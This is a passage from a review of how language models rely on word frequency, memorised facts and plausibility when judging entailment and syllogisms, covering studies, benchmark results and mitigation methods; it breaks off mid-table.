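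Cheng and colleagues tested the role of frequency directly in newer models. They divided Levy/Holt questions into those where the frequency rule gives the correct answer and those where it gives the wrong one, using frequencies from WordFreq, a library that combines several text sources. They then compared each model before and after fine-tuning on one of three datasets:

- RTE contains sentence pairs from sources such as news articles.
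- MNLI combines premises from varied sources with hypotheses that people wrote for the purpose.
- The third dataset comes from entailment graphs, networks of predicates that a program builds from large collections of text. Its hypotheses follow from their premises but are false in the real world, so a model cannot succeed by recalling facts.

In the table, 100 is perfect and guessing scores about 50.

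| Model | Fine-tuning data | Rule correct | Rule wrong | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | None added | 74.0 | 61.7 | 12.3 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Entailment graphs | 85.2 | 62.5 | 22.7 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | RTE | 74.0 | 57.5 | 16.5 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | MNLI | 72.3 | 58.9 | 13.4 |
| Mistral-7B | None added | 65.3 | 57.2 | 8.1 |
| Mistral-7B | Entailment graphs | 83.6 | 58.8 | 24.8 |
| LLaMA-3-70B | None added | 84.3 | 70.6 | 13.7 |
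| LLaMA-3-70B | Entailment graphs | 85.3 | 69.7 | 15.6 |

The gap widened in every comparison, including those with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Fine-tuning on entailment graphs greatly improved the three smaller models, but almost entirely on questions where the frequency rule already gives the right answer. Fine-tuning on RTE or MNLI did not help with those questions and lowered scores on the others by about three or four points.

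In the entailment-graph dataset, the hypothesis's predicates were nearly six times as frequent as the premise's in examples labelled "entails". The difference was only 2% in RTE and 5% in MNLI. For both 8-billion-parameter models that Cheng and colleagues trained on all three datasets, the entailment-graph dataset increased the gap the most. This fits their view that models learn the frequency pattern from the labelled examples, though the datasets also differ in style and sentence length.

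Cheng and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reduces a model's ability to reason from common predicates to rare ones. The RTE and MNLI results modestly support this. With entailment graphs, scores on questions that require this reasoning changed by less than three points in either direction, so the models mostly failed to improve on them rather than getting worse.

### Frequency or generality

Google N-grams and WordFreq do not measure frequency in the models' pre-training data. McKenna and colleagues call their N-gram figures a crude estimate, and a phrase rare in books may be common on the web. Random errors of this kind would normally make the effect look smaller than it is. The two studies also found similar patterns using different sources of counts, so a single faulty source is unlikely to explain both results.

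It is harder to rule out that the models are responding to meaning. A model that uses the fact that "contains" is more general than "consists chiefly of" will usually give the same answers as one that compares how common the two phrases are. Cheng and colleagues describe frequency as a proxy for generality and say this is why learning frequency improves test scores.

Text statistics do carry some information about entailment. In *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024) predicted whether one sentence entails another from the probabilities that language models assign to the sentences occurring together. Their predictions were well above chance across many datasets and models. The test worked in the opposite direction from the one their theory predicted, apparently because people repeat themselves more than the theory allows. These results rely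 on how sentences occur together, which is more informative than the separate frequencies of two predicates.

A method can seem to detect generality while mostly tracking word frequency. Bott and colleagues tested three methods for identifying the more general of two nouns from the contexts in which each appears. All three did almost perfectly when the general noun was much more common, but were mostly wrong when the specific noun was more common. A fourth method, which measures how informative a noun's typical contexts are, was less accurate overall but got many of those difficult pairs right.

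The same approach could separate the two readings in language models. It requires pairs in which the general term is sometimes more common and sometimes rarer, as in the following example.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Answer from frequency | Answer from generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animal X is a poodle | Animal X is a dog | Entails | Entails |
| Animal X is a dog | Animal X is a poodle | Does not entail | Does not entail |
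| Animal X is a cat | Animal X is a mammal | Does not entail | Entails |
| Animal X is a mammal | Animal X is a cat | Entails | Does not entail |

Answers based on generality are correct in every row, and only the questions about cats and mammals can show which cue a model uses. The statements should also be similar in length and contain no familiar names. Such controls are hard to get right. BoOQA's developers made false statements by substituting more specific predicates, and chose ones with frequencies similar to those of the true statements. A classifier that saw only the English statements still scored 51.0, so other clues remained.

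Cheng and colleagues' questions on which the frequency rule is wrong are a rough version of this test. A model that used only frequency would get all of them wrong. Before the added fine-tuning on entailment graphs, the four models scored between 57 and 71 on these questions, so they were also using something else, which may include a grasp of generality. But they scored 8 to 14 points lower than on the other questions, and the fine-tuning barely helped on the questions that contradict the rule. If it had taught the models about generality, scores should have risen on both groups. These results suggest that the models combine some knowledge of meaning with frequency, and that fine-tuning mainly strengthens the use of frequency, unless the questions that contradict the rule are harder for other reasons. A comparison with human accuracy could show whether they are.

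To find out whether pre-training causes the bias, researchers would need to control the corpus. They could invent pairs of verbs and write passages that make clear which verb in each pair is more general. They would then train two models on such passages, making the general verb more common in one corpus and the specific verb more common in the other. The two models should draw the same inferences if they learned the verbs' meanings, but opposite ones if they relied on frequency.

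## How much the two biases distort test scores, and whether later models share them

A model that relies on a bias can still get many questions right. To measure the effect on test scores, McKenna and colleagues divided the Levy/Holt and RTE-1 questions into those where a bias leads to the correct answer, which they call consistent with the bias, and those where it leads to the wrong answer, which they call adversarial.

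The table applies this to attestation bias. As before, a hypothesis counts as attested if the model calls it true when shown it alone.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Attested | Correct answer | Type of question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google bought YouTube | Google owns YouTube | Yes | Entails | Consistent |
| Google owns YouTube | Google bought YouTube | Yes | Does not entail | Adversarial |
| Apple owns Samsung | Apple bought Samsung | No | Does not entail | Consistent |
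| Apple bought Samsung | Apple owns Samsung | No | Entails | Adversarial |

For one of the two biases, the questions are divided differently for each model, because models disagree about which hypotheses are true. For the other, relative frequency bias, the division depends only on the Google N-gram counts, so it is the same for every model. If the two types of question are equally difficult, an unbiased model should do equally well on both.

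### How the score works

For this comparison, the researchers combined each model's answer and confidence into a number between 0 and 1. An answer of "entails" with probability 0.8 becomes 0.5 + 0.4, or 0.9, and "neutral" with probability 0.6 becomes 0.5 − 0.3, or 0.2.

An evaluator can then choose how high this number must be to count as "entails". Lowering this threshold finds more of the true entailments (higher recall) but tends to let in more errors (lower precision). The precision-recall curve shows the precision at each level of recall, and the area under the curve (AUC) summarises performance across all thresholds.

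Suppose a test has two entailments and two non-entailments, and the model ranks them in the order entailment, non-entailment, entailment, non-entailment. Precision is 1 when the threshold reaches the first entailment and 2/3 when it reaches the second. The average of these, 0.83, is a common estimate of the area under the precision-recall curve.

A random ranking gives an area of about *p*, the proportion of entailments in the test. The subsets contain different proportions, so the researchers rescaled the area:

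normalised AUC = (AUC − p) / (1 − p)

In the example, this gives (0.83 − 0.5)/0.5, or 67%. Random guessing scores 0% and a perfect ranking 100%. LLaMA's AUC of 65.0 on the Levy/Holt development questions becomes 30.0 on this scale.

### The gaps

The table gives the normalised AUC on the original questions.

| Dataset and model | Attestation: consistent | Attestation: adversarial | Frequency: consistent | Frequency: adversarial |
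|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levy/Holt, LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 8.1 | 42.1 | 32.3 |
| Levy/Holt, GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 10.8 | 53.5 | 43.2 |
| Levy/Holt, PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 31.5 | 63.3 | 53.0 |
| RTE-1, LLaMA-65B | 62.1 | 37.4 | 55.5 | 51.7 |
| RTE-1, GPT-3.5 | 84.6 | 47.5 | 77.6 | 43.4 |
| RTE-1, PaLM-540B | 87.1 | 83.4 | 87.5 | 81.0 |

When attestation pointed to the wrong answer on Levy/Holt, LLaMA and GPT-3.5 did only slightly better than random guessing. The frequency gaps on that dataset were much smaller, about 10 points. McKenna and colleagues suggest that frequency patterns may be harder for a model to learn than individual statements, and that counts from books only roughly match the training data.

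On RTE-1, PaLM lost 3.7 points on the questions adversarial to attestation, while GPT-3.5 lost 37.1. GPT-3.5 also lost 34.2 points on the frequency comparison, so the effect of frequency is not always small. Both models answered about 87% of RTE-1 questions correctly, so the difference between them can't be seen from accuracy alone.

Each of these gaps combines the help a model gets from a bias on some questions with the harm on others, so it does not show how much the bias raises the model's total score. On the consistent questions, every true entailment has an attested hypothesis and every non-entailment has an unattested one. A model that ignored the premise and checked only whether the hypothesis was true would therefore score 100% on them, but worse than random on the adversarial questions.

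The biases' effect on the total score depends on the mix of questions. Attestation gives the correct answer to 53% to 56% of the Levy/Holt questions, depending on the model, so its help and harm largely cancel out. The frequency rule gives the correct answer to 82% of the questions with a clear difference in frequency.

For example, suppose a model would get 70% of questions right without any bias, and that a bias adds 15 points to its accuracy on consistent questions and subtracts 15 on adversarial ones. If 53% of the questions are consistent, its overall accuracy rises only to 70.9%. If 82% are consistent, it rises to 79.6%. A fairly weak frequency bias could inflate a Levy/Holt score more than a strong attestation bias does.

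### Masking the names

McKenna and colleagues replaced the names with type labels such as "location X" and repeated the comparison. The table shows the Levy/Holt results for attestation.

| Model | Consistent: names | Consistent: labels | Adversarial: names | Adversarial: labels | Gap: names | Gap: labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 65.5 | 52.1 | 8.1 | 34.4 | 57.4 | 17.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.0 | 67.1 | 10.8 | 18.8 | 74.2 | 48.3 |
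| PaLM-540B | 79.1 | 58.1 | 31.5 | 46.6 | 47.6 | 11.5 |

Without the names, all three models did worse on the consistent questions and better on the adversarial ones. If the labels had simply confused the models, both scores should have fallen.

In the frequency comparison, by contrast, masking widened the average gap on Levy/Holt from 10.1 to 16.1 points, which fits the researchers' suggestion that the two biases compete. The average gap on RTE-1 also rose, from 14.8 to 16.5, but LLaMA accounts for the rise. GPT-3.5's gap narrowed slightly and PaLM's hardly changed.

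### Whether the adversarial questions are simply harder

The adversarial questions may be harder for reasons unrelated to the bias, and the way McKenna and colleagues divided the questions makes this likely. "Geysers are common to New Zealand" entails "Geysers are found in New Zealand", and Levy/Holt includes the pair in both directions. Suppose a model judges the "common" statement true but does not accept the "found" statement. Both questions are then adversarial, because the model accepts the "common" hypothesis, which the "found" premise does not entail, and does not accept the "found" hypothesis, which the "common" premise does entail.

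A model that makes these two judgements may not have learned that "common to" implies "found in". For other pairs, the dataset's label may be wrong. In either case, the model would do badly on the pair even without attestation bias. If a model accepts only the more general statement, its answers to both questions are consistent.

The paper doesn't report how many pairs have both questions in the same subset. Researchers could avoid the problem by using only pairs for which the model judges both statements true or judges neither true. Each pair would then contribute one question to each subset, and the same predicates would appear in both.

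When the researchers used the three models' majority vote to decide which hypotheses were attested, the gap rose slightly to 58.8 points for LLaMA and 52.4 for PaLM, but fell from 74.2 to 47.3 for GPT-3.5. Quirks of GPT-3.5 may therefore have enlarged its original gap. However, the majority-vote check does not rule out that the adversarial questions are hard for all three models.

The results with masked names are better evidence because the predicates are the same in both versions. Removing the names closed 69% of LLaMA's gap, 76% of PaLM's and 35% of GPT-3.5's. The difficulty of the predicates alone cannot explain these reductions. But GPT-3.5 still had a gap of 48.3 points, and it judged only two of the hypotheses true once labels replaced the names. Most of its original gap therefore seems to come from something other than recalling statements about the names, plausibly from harder questions.

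The evidence from masking is weaker on RTE-1. GPT-3.5's gap narrowed from 37.1 to 23.7 points, but LLaMA's widened from 24.7 to 28.8. PaLM did 6.3 points better on the adversarial questions than on the consistent ones.

Masking can also make a question harder by removing useful information. *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) uses a control model to account for this. The study masked names in already fact-checked claims and compared the control with models trained on text from the relevant period. With names masked, those models became much more inclined to reject true claims, while the control became more confident in them. A similar control for Levy/Holt would be hard to find, since most of its statements are old and general.

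### GPT-4

In an appendix, McKenna and colleagues tested GPT-4 on the Levy/Holt questions without solved examples. OpenAI did not provide the model's probabilities, so the researchers could not calculate the AUC. They instead used the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. They split the attestation questions according to the majority vote of the three older models.

| Questions | F1 from always answering "entails" | GPT-4's F1 | Improvement |
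|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation, consistent | 70.3 | 85.1 | 14.8 |
| Attestation, adversarial | 62.0 | 67.6 | 5.6 |
| Frequency, consistent | 66.7 | 74.6 | 7.9 |
| Frequency, adversarial | 66.7 | 69.7 | 3.0 |

GPT-4's score was 17.5 points lower on the questions adversarial to attestation. Almost half of that difference arises because a smaller share of those questions are true entailments (about 45%, compared with 54%), which lowers the F1 score of even a model that always answers "entails". When scores are measured as improvement over that baseline, the difference is 9.2 points for attestation and 4.9 for frequency.

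The researchers conclude that GPT-4 has the same weaknesses as the other models. The direction of the results supports this conclusion, but the size of the effect is uncertain. GPT-4 may disagree with the older models about which hypotheses are true, which would make the division of the questions less accurate for GPT-4. The adversarial questions may also be harder, both for GPT-4 and for the other models.

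### Direct tests of newer models

The most recent direct measurement of attestation bias is in *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025), which still found gaps of 19 to 33 points in Llama 3, Mistral and a smaller model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. No one appears to have published such a measurement for a model released in 2026. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports errors in newer models, but those errors involve failing to apply facts, not affirming conclusions that a premise doesn't support.

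Some related research has tested whether belief affects newer models' judgements about logical arguments, and other research has tested what these models do when a document contradicts something they have memorised.

### Belief bias in syllogisms

The argument "All flowers need water; roses need water; therefore roses are flowers" has a true conclusion, but it doesn't follow from the premises. The same form of argument would show that mice are insects, because both need oxygen. A model with belief bias is more likely to accept the argument about roses than the one about mice.

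*Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) first reported this pattern in language models. A later revision covers GPT-3.5, the older Chinchilla and several versions of PaLM 2. Every model judged syllogisms more accurately when logic and belief led to the same answer. The main error was calling an argument valid because its conclusion was believable. People made the same error about 90% of the time in a 1983 experiment the paper cites.

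Lampinen and colleagues found no significant effect of belief on a simple NLI task. They gave models and people an unfinished inference, "If puddles are bigger than seas, then...", to complete with either "seas are bigger than puddles" or "seas are smaller than puddles". Both usually chose correctly, even though the correct answer is false in the real world. The researchers note that content tends to have a greater effect on difficult reasoning tasks. This could explain why McKenna and colleagues found a strong effect with directional entailments, which were much harder for the models.

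Later models are less biased, especially when they reason in steps before answering. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* tested ten Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on 1,280 syllogisms, half with true conclusions and half with false ones. The table shows how often two of the models labeled an argument valid.

| Model and method | Invalid, true conclusion | Invalid, false conclusion | Valid, true conclusion | Valid, false conclusion |
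|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, direct answer | 32.5% | 2.0% | 100% | 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B, step by step | 13.4% | 0% | 98.7% | 93.1% |
| Qwen3-14B, direct answer | 9.2% | 2.9% | 97.3% | 60.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, step by step | 0.9% | 0.1% | 95.3% | 92.5% |

The researchers summarise the bias as a content effect, which is the average drop in accuracy that misleading conclusions cause across valid and invalid arguments. It runs from −1 to 1, and zero means no bias. Step-by-step reasoning reduced it from 0.348 to 0.096 in Qwen2.5-32B and from 0.213 to 0.014 in Qwen3-14B.

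Much of the belief bias in Qwen3-14B's direct answers came from rejecting valid arguments with false conclusions. The model wrongly accepted few invalid arguments, even when their conclusions were true. A single belief-bias score can therefore overstate a model's tendency to affirm unsupported claims.

The same study looked for the source of the bias inside the models. The researchers found a direction that represents validity by averaging a model's internal activity when it called arguments valid and subtracting the average when it called them invalid. They found a direction for truth in the same way. The two directions were similar, and shifting a model's activity along the truth direction often reversed its judgement of whether an argument was valid. This is causal evidence that the model's judgements of truth and validity are linked.

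They suspect that the link comes from the training data, because most valid arguments people write also have true premises. A model would then see few valid arguments with false premises and learn to treat truth as a sign of validity. They did not test this explanation.

*Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* reports much larger differences between models. It measures the gap in accuracy between questions where logic and belief agree and questions where they conflict. The gap was 46.9 points for Llama 3.2 3B and 31.6 for Llama 3.3 70B, but only 1.4 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.8 for GPT-OSS-20B. It was still 28.0 points for Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking, which the developers trained to reason at length.

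The larger gaps may not reflect belief, however. Half of the 160 syllogisms use invented words such as "blargs", and the study counts their conclusions as unbelievable. Its totals imply that logic and belief agree on 82 questions, of which 64 are invalid arguments, and conflict on 78, of which 58 are valid. A model that rejected every argument would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, a gap of 52 points without any belief bias.

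This probably explains the result for Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking, which rejected 57% of the valid arguments but accepted almost no invalid ones. That tendency alone would produce a gap of about 30 points, slightly more than the study found. The small gaps for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-OSS-20B are more informative, because both models were almost always right on both kinds of question. *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11* (2026) describes a newer competition dataset of 960 syllogisms that balances valid and invalid arguments across believable and unbelievable conclusions, which should avoid the problem.

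Some tests on which models score highly also fail to measure the error that matters most here, which is accepting an invalid argument because its conclusion is believable. *BIS Reasoning 1.0* (Nguyen, Tachibana and colleagues, 2025) tested models on Japanese syllogisms that are valid but have unbelievable conclusions. GPT-5-mini scored about 99.7%, Qwen3-32B about 99% and GPT-4o around 80%. The two higher-scoring models can therefore accept a conclusion that conflicts with what they have learned. But a model that called every argument valid would score 100%, so the test cannot show whether they also accept invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

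Step-by-step reasoning doesn't always help. *Abstract Activation Spaces for Content-Invariant Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that were told to ignore plausibility but wrote out plausible steps and then reached the conclusion that matched their beliefs. It presents this failure as frequent when logic and belief conflict. The Qwen results suggest that reasoning can greatly reduce the bias on average, but an explanation that looks logical doesn't guarantee that the model judged the argument on its logic.

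A newer model can also be strongly biased towards its own earlier answer. *DERELAB* (2026) tested whether models revise a conclusion when they receive new evidence about rules that normally hold but have exceptions. GPT-5.1 responded correctly in 97.0% of cases where the evidence agreed with its previous answer and in 3.5% of cases where it did not. On another kind of reasoning in the same study, the figures were 95.8% and 71.2%. The result shows that near-perfect scores on syllogisms need not carry over to other kinds of reasoning, but it is not evidence of attestation bias, because the prior belief comes from the conversation instead of pre-training.

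### Documents that contradict a model's memory

In a knowledge conflict, the text in a prompt contradicts what a model has learned. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) gives the example of a question that follows the statement "The capital of France is London". A model that answers "Paris" has relied on its memory, as a model with attestation bias does. But in the random-premise test, the premise usually neither supports nor contradicts the hypothesis. A model could therefore follow a document that clearly contradicts its memory and still fill in from memory a fact that the document leaves out.

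Results of such tests vary widely with the evidence. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) compares several earlier studies. When Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced a name in a passage, the model kept to its memorised answer 47% of the time. When Xie and colleagues (2024) supplied fluent passages supporting a different answer, models followed them 96% of the time. Chen and colleagues (2022) used 50 to 100 passages per question and found that models relied on memory in fewer than 3.6% of cases. The 2026 paper attributes the differences to the quality and amount of evidence, although the studies also used different models.

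Models can also make the opposite mistake. The same paper reports that GPT-5.2's accuracy on tasks that required its own knowledge fell from 89.2% to 33.7% when the prompt included plausible but false information. A model that always followed the supplied text would avoid attestation bias but repeat the text's errors when a user wanted to know what was true.

*Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) found that models were harder to persuade about facts that change over time or are in dispute. Whether a fact was changeable or disputed predicted their resistance more consistently than how popular it was. This is a problem for systems that supply current documents to correct outdated knowledge, because facts that change are the ones most likely to need correcting.

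*Cited but Unused* (2026) examined systems that search for passages and cite them in their answers. The researchers replaced the correct value in every passage a model received, so a model that still gave the original value must have recalled it from memory. Qwen2.5-7B gave the original value with a citation in 35 cases, and none of the cited passages contained that value. When the model used the supplied text, 96.5% of the cited passages contained the value it gave.

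They then used an NLI classifier to check whether each cited passage supported the claim. Its AUROC for identifying claims from memory was 0.532, close to the 0.5 expected by chance. On average, claims from memory received a higher entailment score (0.329) than claims based on the passages (0.214). The classifier may give higher scores to statements that match its own training data, but they did not test this, and differences in wording could also explain the scores.

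The closest recent example of attestation bias comes from *When Citations Mislead?* (2026), which asked seven models whether particular court decisions supported a set of claims. Some models marked a claim as supported because it was correct as a general statement of law, even though the decision did not contain it. Of the claims, 290 (8.54% of the dataset) were misclassified by at least three models, including eight that all seven misclassified. These figures include every kind of error, such as missing a small change to a name, so they do not show how often legal knowledge was the cause.

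## Methods that reduce reliance on memorised claims

Telling GPT-3.5 to ignore whether statements were true did little to reduce attestation bias. Researchers have since tried stronger methods. Some train a model on inferences it cannot judge from memory, and others change the question before the model answers it.

### Training on valid inferences with false conclusions

In *Neutralizing Bias in LLM Reasoning using Entailment Graphs*, Cheng and colleagues fine-tuned models on inferences that are valid but mostly contradict the facts. They started from entailment graphs that a program had built from news text without hand-labelled pairs of predicates. Such programs typically compare the names that appear with each predicate. If most pairs of names that appear with "acquired" also appear with "owns", but not the reverse, the program infers that "acquired" entails "owns".

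The researchers then filled the predicates with random names. For example, if the graph links "was the chief executive of" to "worked for", and the random names are Steve Jobs and Toyota, the training example becomes "If Steve Jobs was the chief executive of Toyota, then Steve Jobs worked for Toyota". Both clauses are false, but the second follows from the first.

The training set contained 5,500 inferences that hold and 5,500 that do not. Because the names were random, nearly all the hypotheses were false in both groups, so a model that checked only whether the hypothesis was true would do no better than guessing. The model therefore had to use the predicates to reduce its loss.

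Cheng and colleagues applied light fine-tuning, which adjusts only a small number of parameters, to four models: Llama 3 with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, Mistral-7B, and an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They measured attestation bias with a random-premise test, using this score:

bias score = P("entails" | hypothesis attested) − P("entails" | hypothesis not attested)

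A score of zero means the model's beliefs about the hypothesis make no difference. The table shows Llama-3-8B's score in percentage points and its area under the precision-recall curve (AUC) on Levy/Holt.

| Method | Bias score | Levy/Holt AUC |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.1 | 66.9 |
| Step-by-step prompting | 13.9 | 62.4 |
| Fine-tuning on the new inferences | 6.0 | 73.7 |

Fine-tuning removed about three-quarters of the measured bias and improved the model's inferences. Prompting the model to reason in steps removed 40% of the bias but made its inferences worse.

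These scores are differences, so they are not comparable with the ratios of about 2 that McKenna and colleagues found in older models. A difference depends on how often a model answers "entails" overall. A model that affirms 40% of attested hypotheses and 20% of others has a difference of 20 points and a ratio of 2. If those rates fall to 10% and 5%, the difference falls to 5 points but the ratio is still 2. Expressed as differences, the older results were 19.0 points for LLaMA-65B, 20.0 for PaLM and 22.5 for GPT-3.5, so Llama-3-8B began with a bias of similar size.

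Some of the fall from 23.1 to 6.0 could therefore come from the model rejecting more hypotheses of every kind. But that would not explain the higher AUC, which depends on how well the model ranks entailments above other pairs.

### Limits of the fine-tuning

The improvement on Levy/Holt may have another explanation. In a later study of word frequency, Cheng and colleagues found that fine-tuning on entailment graphs helped the smaller models almost only on questions where the frequency rule already gives the right answer.

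This happens because valid inferences in the training set tend to have the more common predicate in the hypothesis, while in invalid ones the premise's predicates are more than three times as frequent as the hypothesis's. Random names make belief useless for predicting the label, but word frequency still predicts it very well.

The model's remaining errors fit this explanation. Before fine-tuning, the entailments that Llama-3-8B missed had premises slightly rarer than their hypotheses on average. After fine-tuning, the entailments it missed had premises about three times as common as their hypotheses. The fine-tuning seems to have reduced one bias partly by strengthening another. Fine-tuning on pairs in which frequency does not predict the label would show how much of the gain depends on frequency.

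The gains were also uneven, and the 70-billion-parameter model barely improved, perhaps because it already handled these inferences fairly well. Both Llama models scored slightly lower on SNLI, the dataset built from photo captions, so the abstract's claim that the method "consistently improves" inference is a little too strong. Cheng and colleagues tested only NLI, so their results do not show whether a fine-tuned model would summarise documents more faithfully or answer questions from them more reliably.

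### Reasoning in steps

Step-by-step prompting asks a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. On syllogisms, it reduced belief bias and improved accuracy. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* reports that overall accuracy rose from 81.6% to 94.6% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 86.5% to 96.7% for Qwen3-14B.

AUC may be lower on Levy/Holt because the tasks differ. A syllogism contains everything needed to judge it, so a model can check its form one step at a time. To decide whether "is preferred for" entails "cures", a model has to know what the phrases mean, and writing more steps does not supply that knowledge. AUC could also fall even if the number of correct answers did not. After writing an argument for one answer, a model may give that answer nearly all the probability, which leaves less information for ranking the questions by confidence.

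In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, Gui and Ji (2025) tested step-by-step prompting on larger models with PrOntoQA, a set of yes/no questions about what follows from given facts and rules. They used three versions of the questions: one with familiar content, one with terms swapped so that the content conflicts with common sense, and one with terms replaced by random strings such as "xvua". The table gives accuracy in percent.

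| Model and prompt | Familiar | Swapped | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, direct answer | 83.50 | 61.25 | 78.00 |
| GPT-4o-mini, step by step | 87.00 | 74.00 | 80.05 |
| GPT-4o-mini, step by step with solved examples | 85.75 | 70.05 | 74.05 |
| GPT-4o, direct answer | 85.00 | 67.00 | 78.25 |
| GPT-4o, step by step | 86.50 | 80.25 | 80.50 |
| GPT-4o, step by step with solved examples | 86.50 | 73.50 | 80.00 |

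Step-by-step reasoning helped most where the content was misleading. It cut GPT-4o's gap between familiar and swapped questions from 18 points to about 6, but made its answers longer. Adding solved examples widened the gap again, to 13 points. McKenna and colleagues needed solved examples to get LLaMA and PaLM to do their task at all, so examples can help a weak model understand a task but mislead a stronger one.

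The random strings are a simple form of masking. When the models answered directly, accuracy was 11 to 17 points higher on random strings than on swapped terms, which means that much of the difficulty came from the misleading content. Accuracy was still lower than on familiar content, where what the models had learned often supported the right answer.

### Replacing events with letters

Gui and Ji's own method, causality-aware post-training, removes the familiar content before both training and testing. It replaces whole events, such as "the husband sets the alarm", where the earlier masking experiments replaced only names. The procedure has four steps:

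1. GPT-4o-mini identifies the events in a question and marks each one with a symbol, guided by two or three examples that people have corrected.
2. A program checks that the symbols are consistent and repeats the first step if they are not.
3. The program assigns a random capital letter to each symbol.
4. The researchers fine-tune a smaller model on the rewritten questions, with their reasoning and answers.

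In one question from CLadder, a test of causal reasoning, an alarm rings 42% of the time when the husband does not set it and 51% of the time when he does. The task is to decide whether setting the alarm makes ringing more likely. If symbols replace the words, the husband might become "K" and the alarm "R", and the model must determine whether K = 1 (the husband sets the alarm) raises the probability of R = 1 (the alarm rings). It does, by 9 percentage points, and the calculation does not depend on anything the model has learned about husbands or alarms.

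The letters are random for each question because a fixed code would create a new shortcut. If "K" usually appeared in questions with the answer "yes", the model could learn that link instead of the reasoning.

Gui and Ji justify the method with a diagram of cause and effect in which a question combines events with a logical structure *s*, and only the structure determines the answer. With random letters, the prediction should reduce to:

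P(answer | question) = sum over *s* of P(answer | *s*) × P(*s* | question)

The first probability is the chance of each answer for a given structure, and the second is the chance that the question has that structure. The events no longer appear in the formula. This relies on the assumptions that the meaning of the events is irrelevant to the answer and that GPT-4o-mini can identify events without relying on its own biases.

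The table shows PrOntoQA results for Qwen2.5-3B, which the researchers fine-tuned to write out its reasoning. The full training set is 90% of the data.

| Training | Familiar | Swapped | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 100 examples | 99.50 | 70.75 | 79.00 |
| With letters, 100 examples | 87.50 | 82.50 | 81.00 |
| Ordinary, full set | 100.00 | 74.00 | 83.75 |
| With letters, full set | 99.50 | 93.00 | 96.75 |

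Ordinary fine-tuning produced near-perfect scores on familiar questions but much lower scores on others, and training on 90% of the data gave barely better results than training on 100 examples. Replacing events with letters raised the score on swapped questions by 19 points with the full set. If the replacement worked perfectly and the three versions of the questions had the same structure, the fine-tuned model would score about equally on all of them. The remaining 6.5-point gap suggests that some of the original content still affects the answer, or that GPT-4o-mini makes more mistakes when rewriting unusual questions.

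The loss on familiar questions was within 3% with the full set but 12 points with 100 PrOntoQA examples, although the paper describes it as consistently within 3%. This kind of loss is partly intended, because the method removes a shortcut that gave correct answers.

With 100 training examples, the letters raised accuracy by 7 to 9 points on all three versions of CLadder, but with the full training set, ordinary fine-tuning did just as well. Gui and Ji had already found little sign of pre-training bias on CLadder, so the gain with 100 examples probably came from making the questions simpler and more alike.

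The paper also reports that the 3-billion-parameter model outperformed larger ones after fine-tuning on 100 examples. The small model beat GPT-4o on most of the tests, but GPT-4o was not fine-tuned, and GPT-4o-mini rewrote every question before the small model received it.

The method suits problems that can be answered from their logical form alone. *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) similarly reduces syllogisms to their abstract structure, and reports much smaller content effects with good accuracy. The same step would make the Levy/Holt questions impossible to answer, because if "the team defeated its rivals" becomes A and "the team played its rivals" becomes B, reasoning cannot establish that A entails B. Gui and Ji acknowledge that their method may remove useful context in tasks that require understanding a text.

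### Turning the premise into familiar facts

*Explicit Inductive Inference using Large Language Models* takes the opposite approach, using the model's memory to test whether a premise entails a hypothesis. It keeps the predicates but replaces the names with ones that make the premise a familiar fact, then has the model judge from memory whether the hypothesis is true. A true premise can only entail a true hypothesis, so if the hypothesis is true in case after case, the premise probably entails it.

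An example from the paper is "If lions are fed on hay, then lions eat hay". The inference is valid, but a model may reject it because lions do not eat hay. The program first prompts the model to label lions and hay by type, as an animal and a food. The model then lists familiar facts of the same form, such as "cows are fed on hay" and "pandas are fed on bamboo". The conclusions "cows eat hay" and "pandas eat bamboo" are true, so attestation bias leads to the right answer. The program averages the model's probabilities across all the versions.

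The type labels preserve meaning. A medicine that kills a disease cures it, but a person who kills an animal does not cure it.

The same procedure can expose an unsupported inference, such as concluding "Google bought YouTube" from "Google owns YouTube". The table uses invented probabilities to show how other cases could correct this inference.

| New premise | New hypothesis | Probability of "entails" |
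|---|---|---|
| Disney owns Pixar | Disney bought Pixar | 0.95 |
| Amazon owns Twitch | Amazon bought Twitch | 0.95 |
| Sony owns PlayStation | Sony bought PlayStation | 0.10 |
| Microsoft owns Windows | Microsoft bought Windows | 0.10 |

If the model gave the original question a probability of 0.90, the average of 0.525 is a large correction. But this correction depends on the model naming PlayStation and Windows, which Sony and Microsoft developed themselves. If the model had listed famous acquisitions instead, the average would have confirmed the mistake. The researchers ask for varied examples because they recognise that the method offers only statistical support.

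GPT-3.5-Turbo and Llama-3-70B were tested on the directional Levy/Holt questions, typically with about ten new versions of each question. The scores are normalised AUC, where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect. In the last two columns, "helps" means attestation gives the right answer and "misleads" means it gives the wrong one.

| Model and method | All questions | Attestation helps | Attestation misleads |
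|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, original names | 23.9 | 82.0 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5, type labels | 25.9 | 69.4 | 0.5 |
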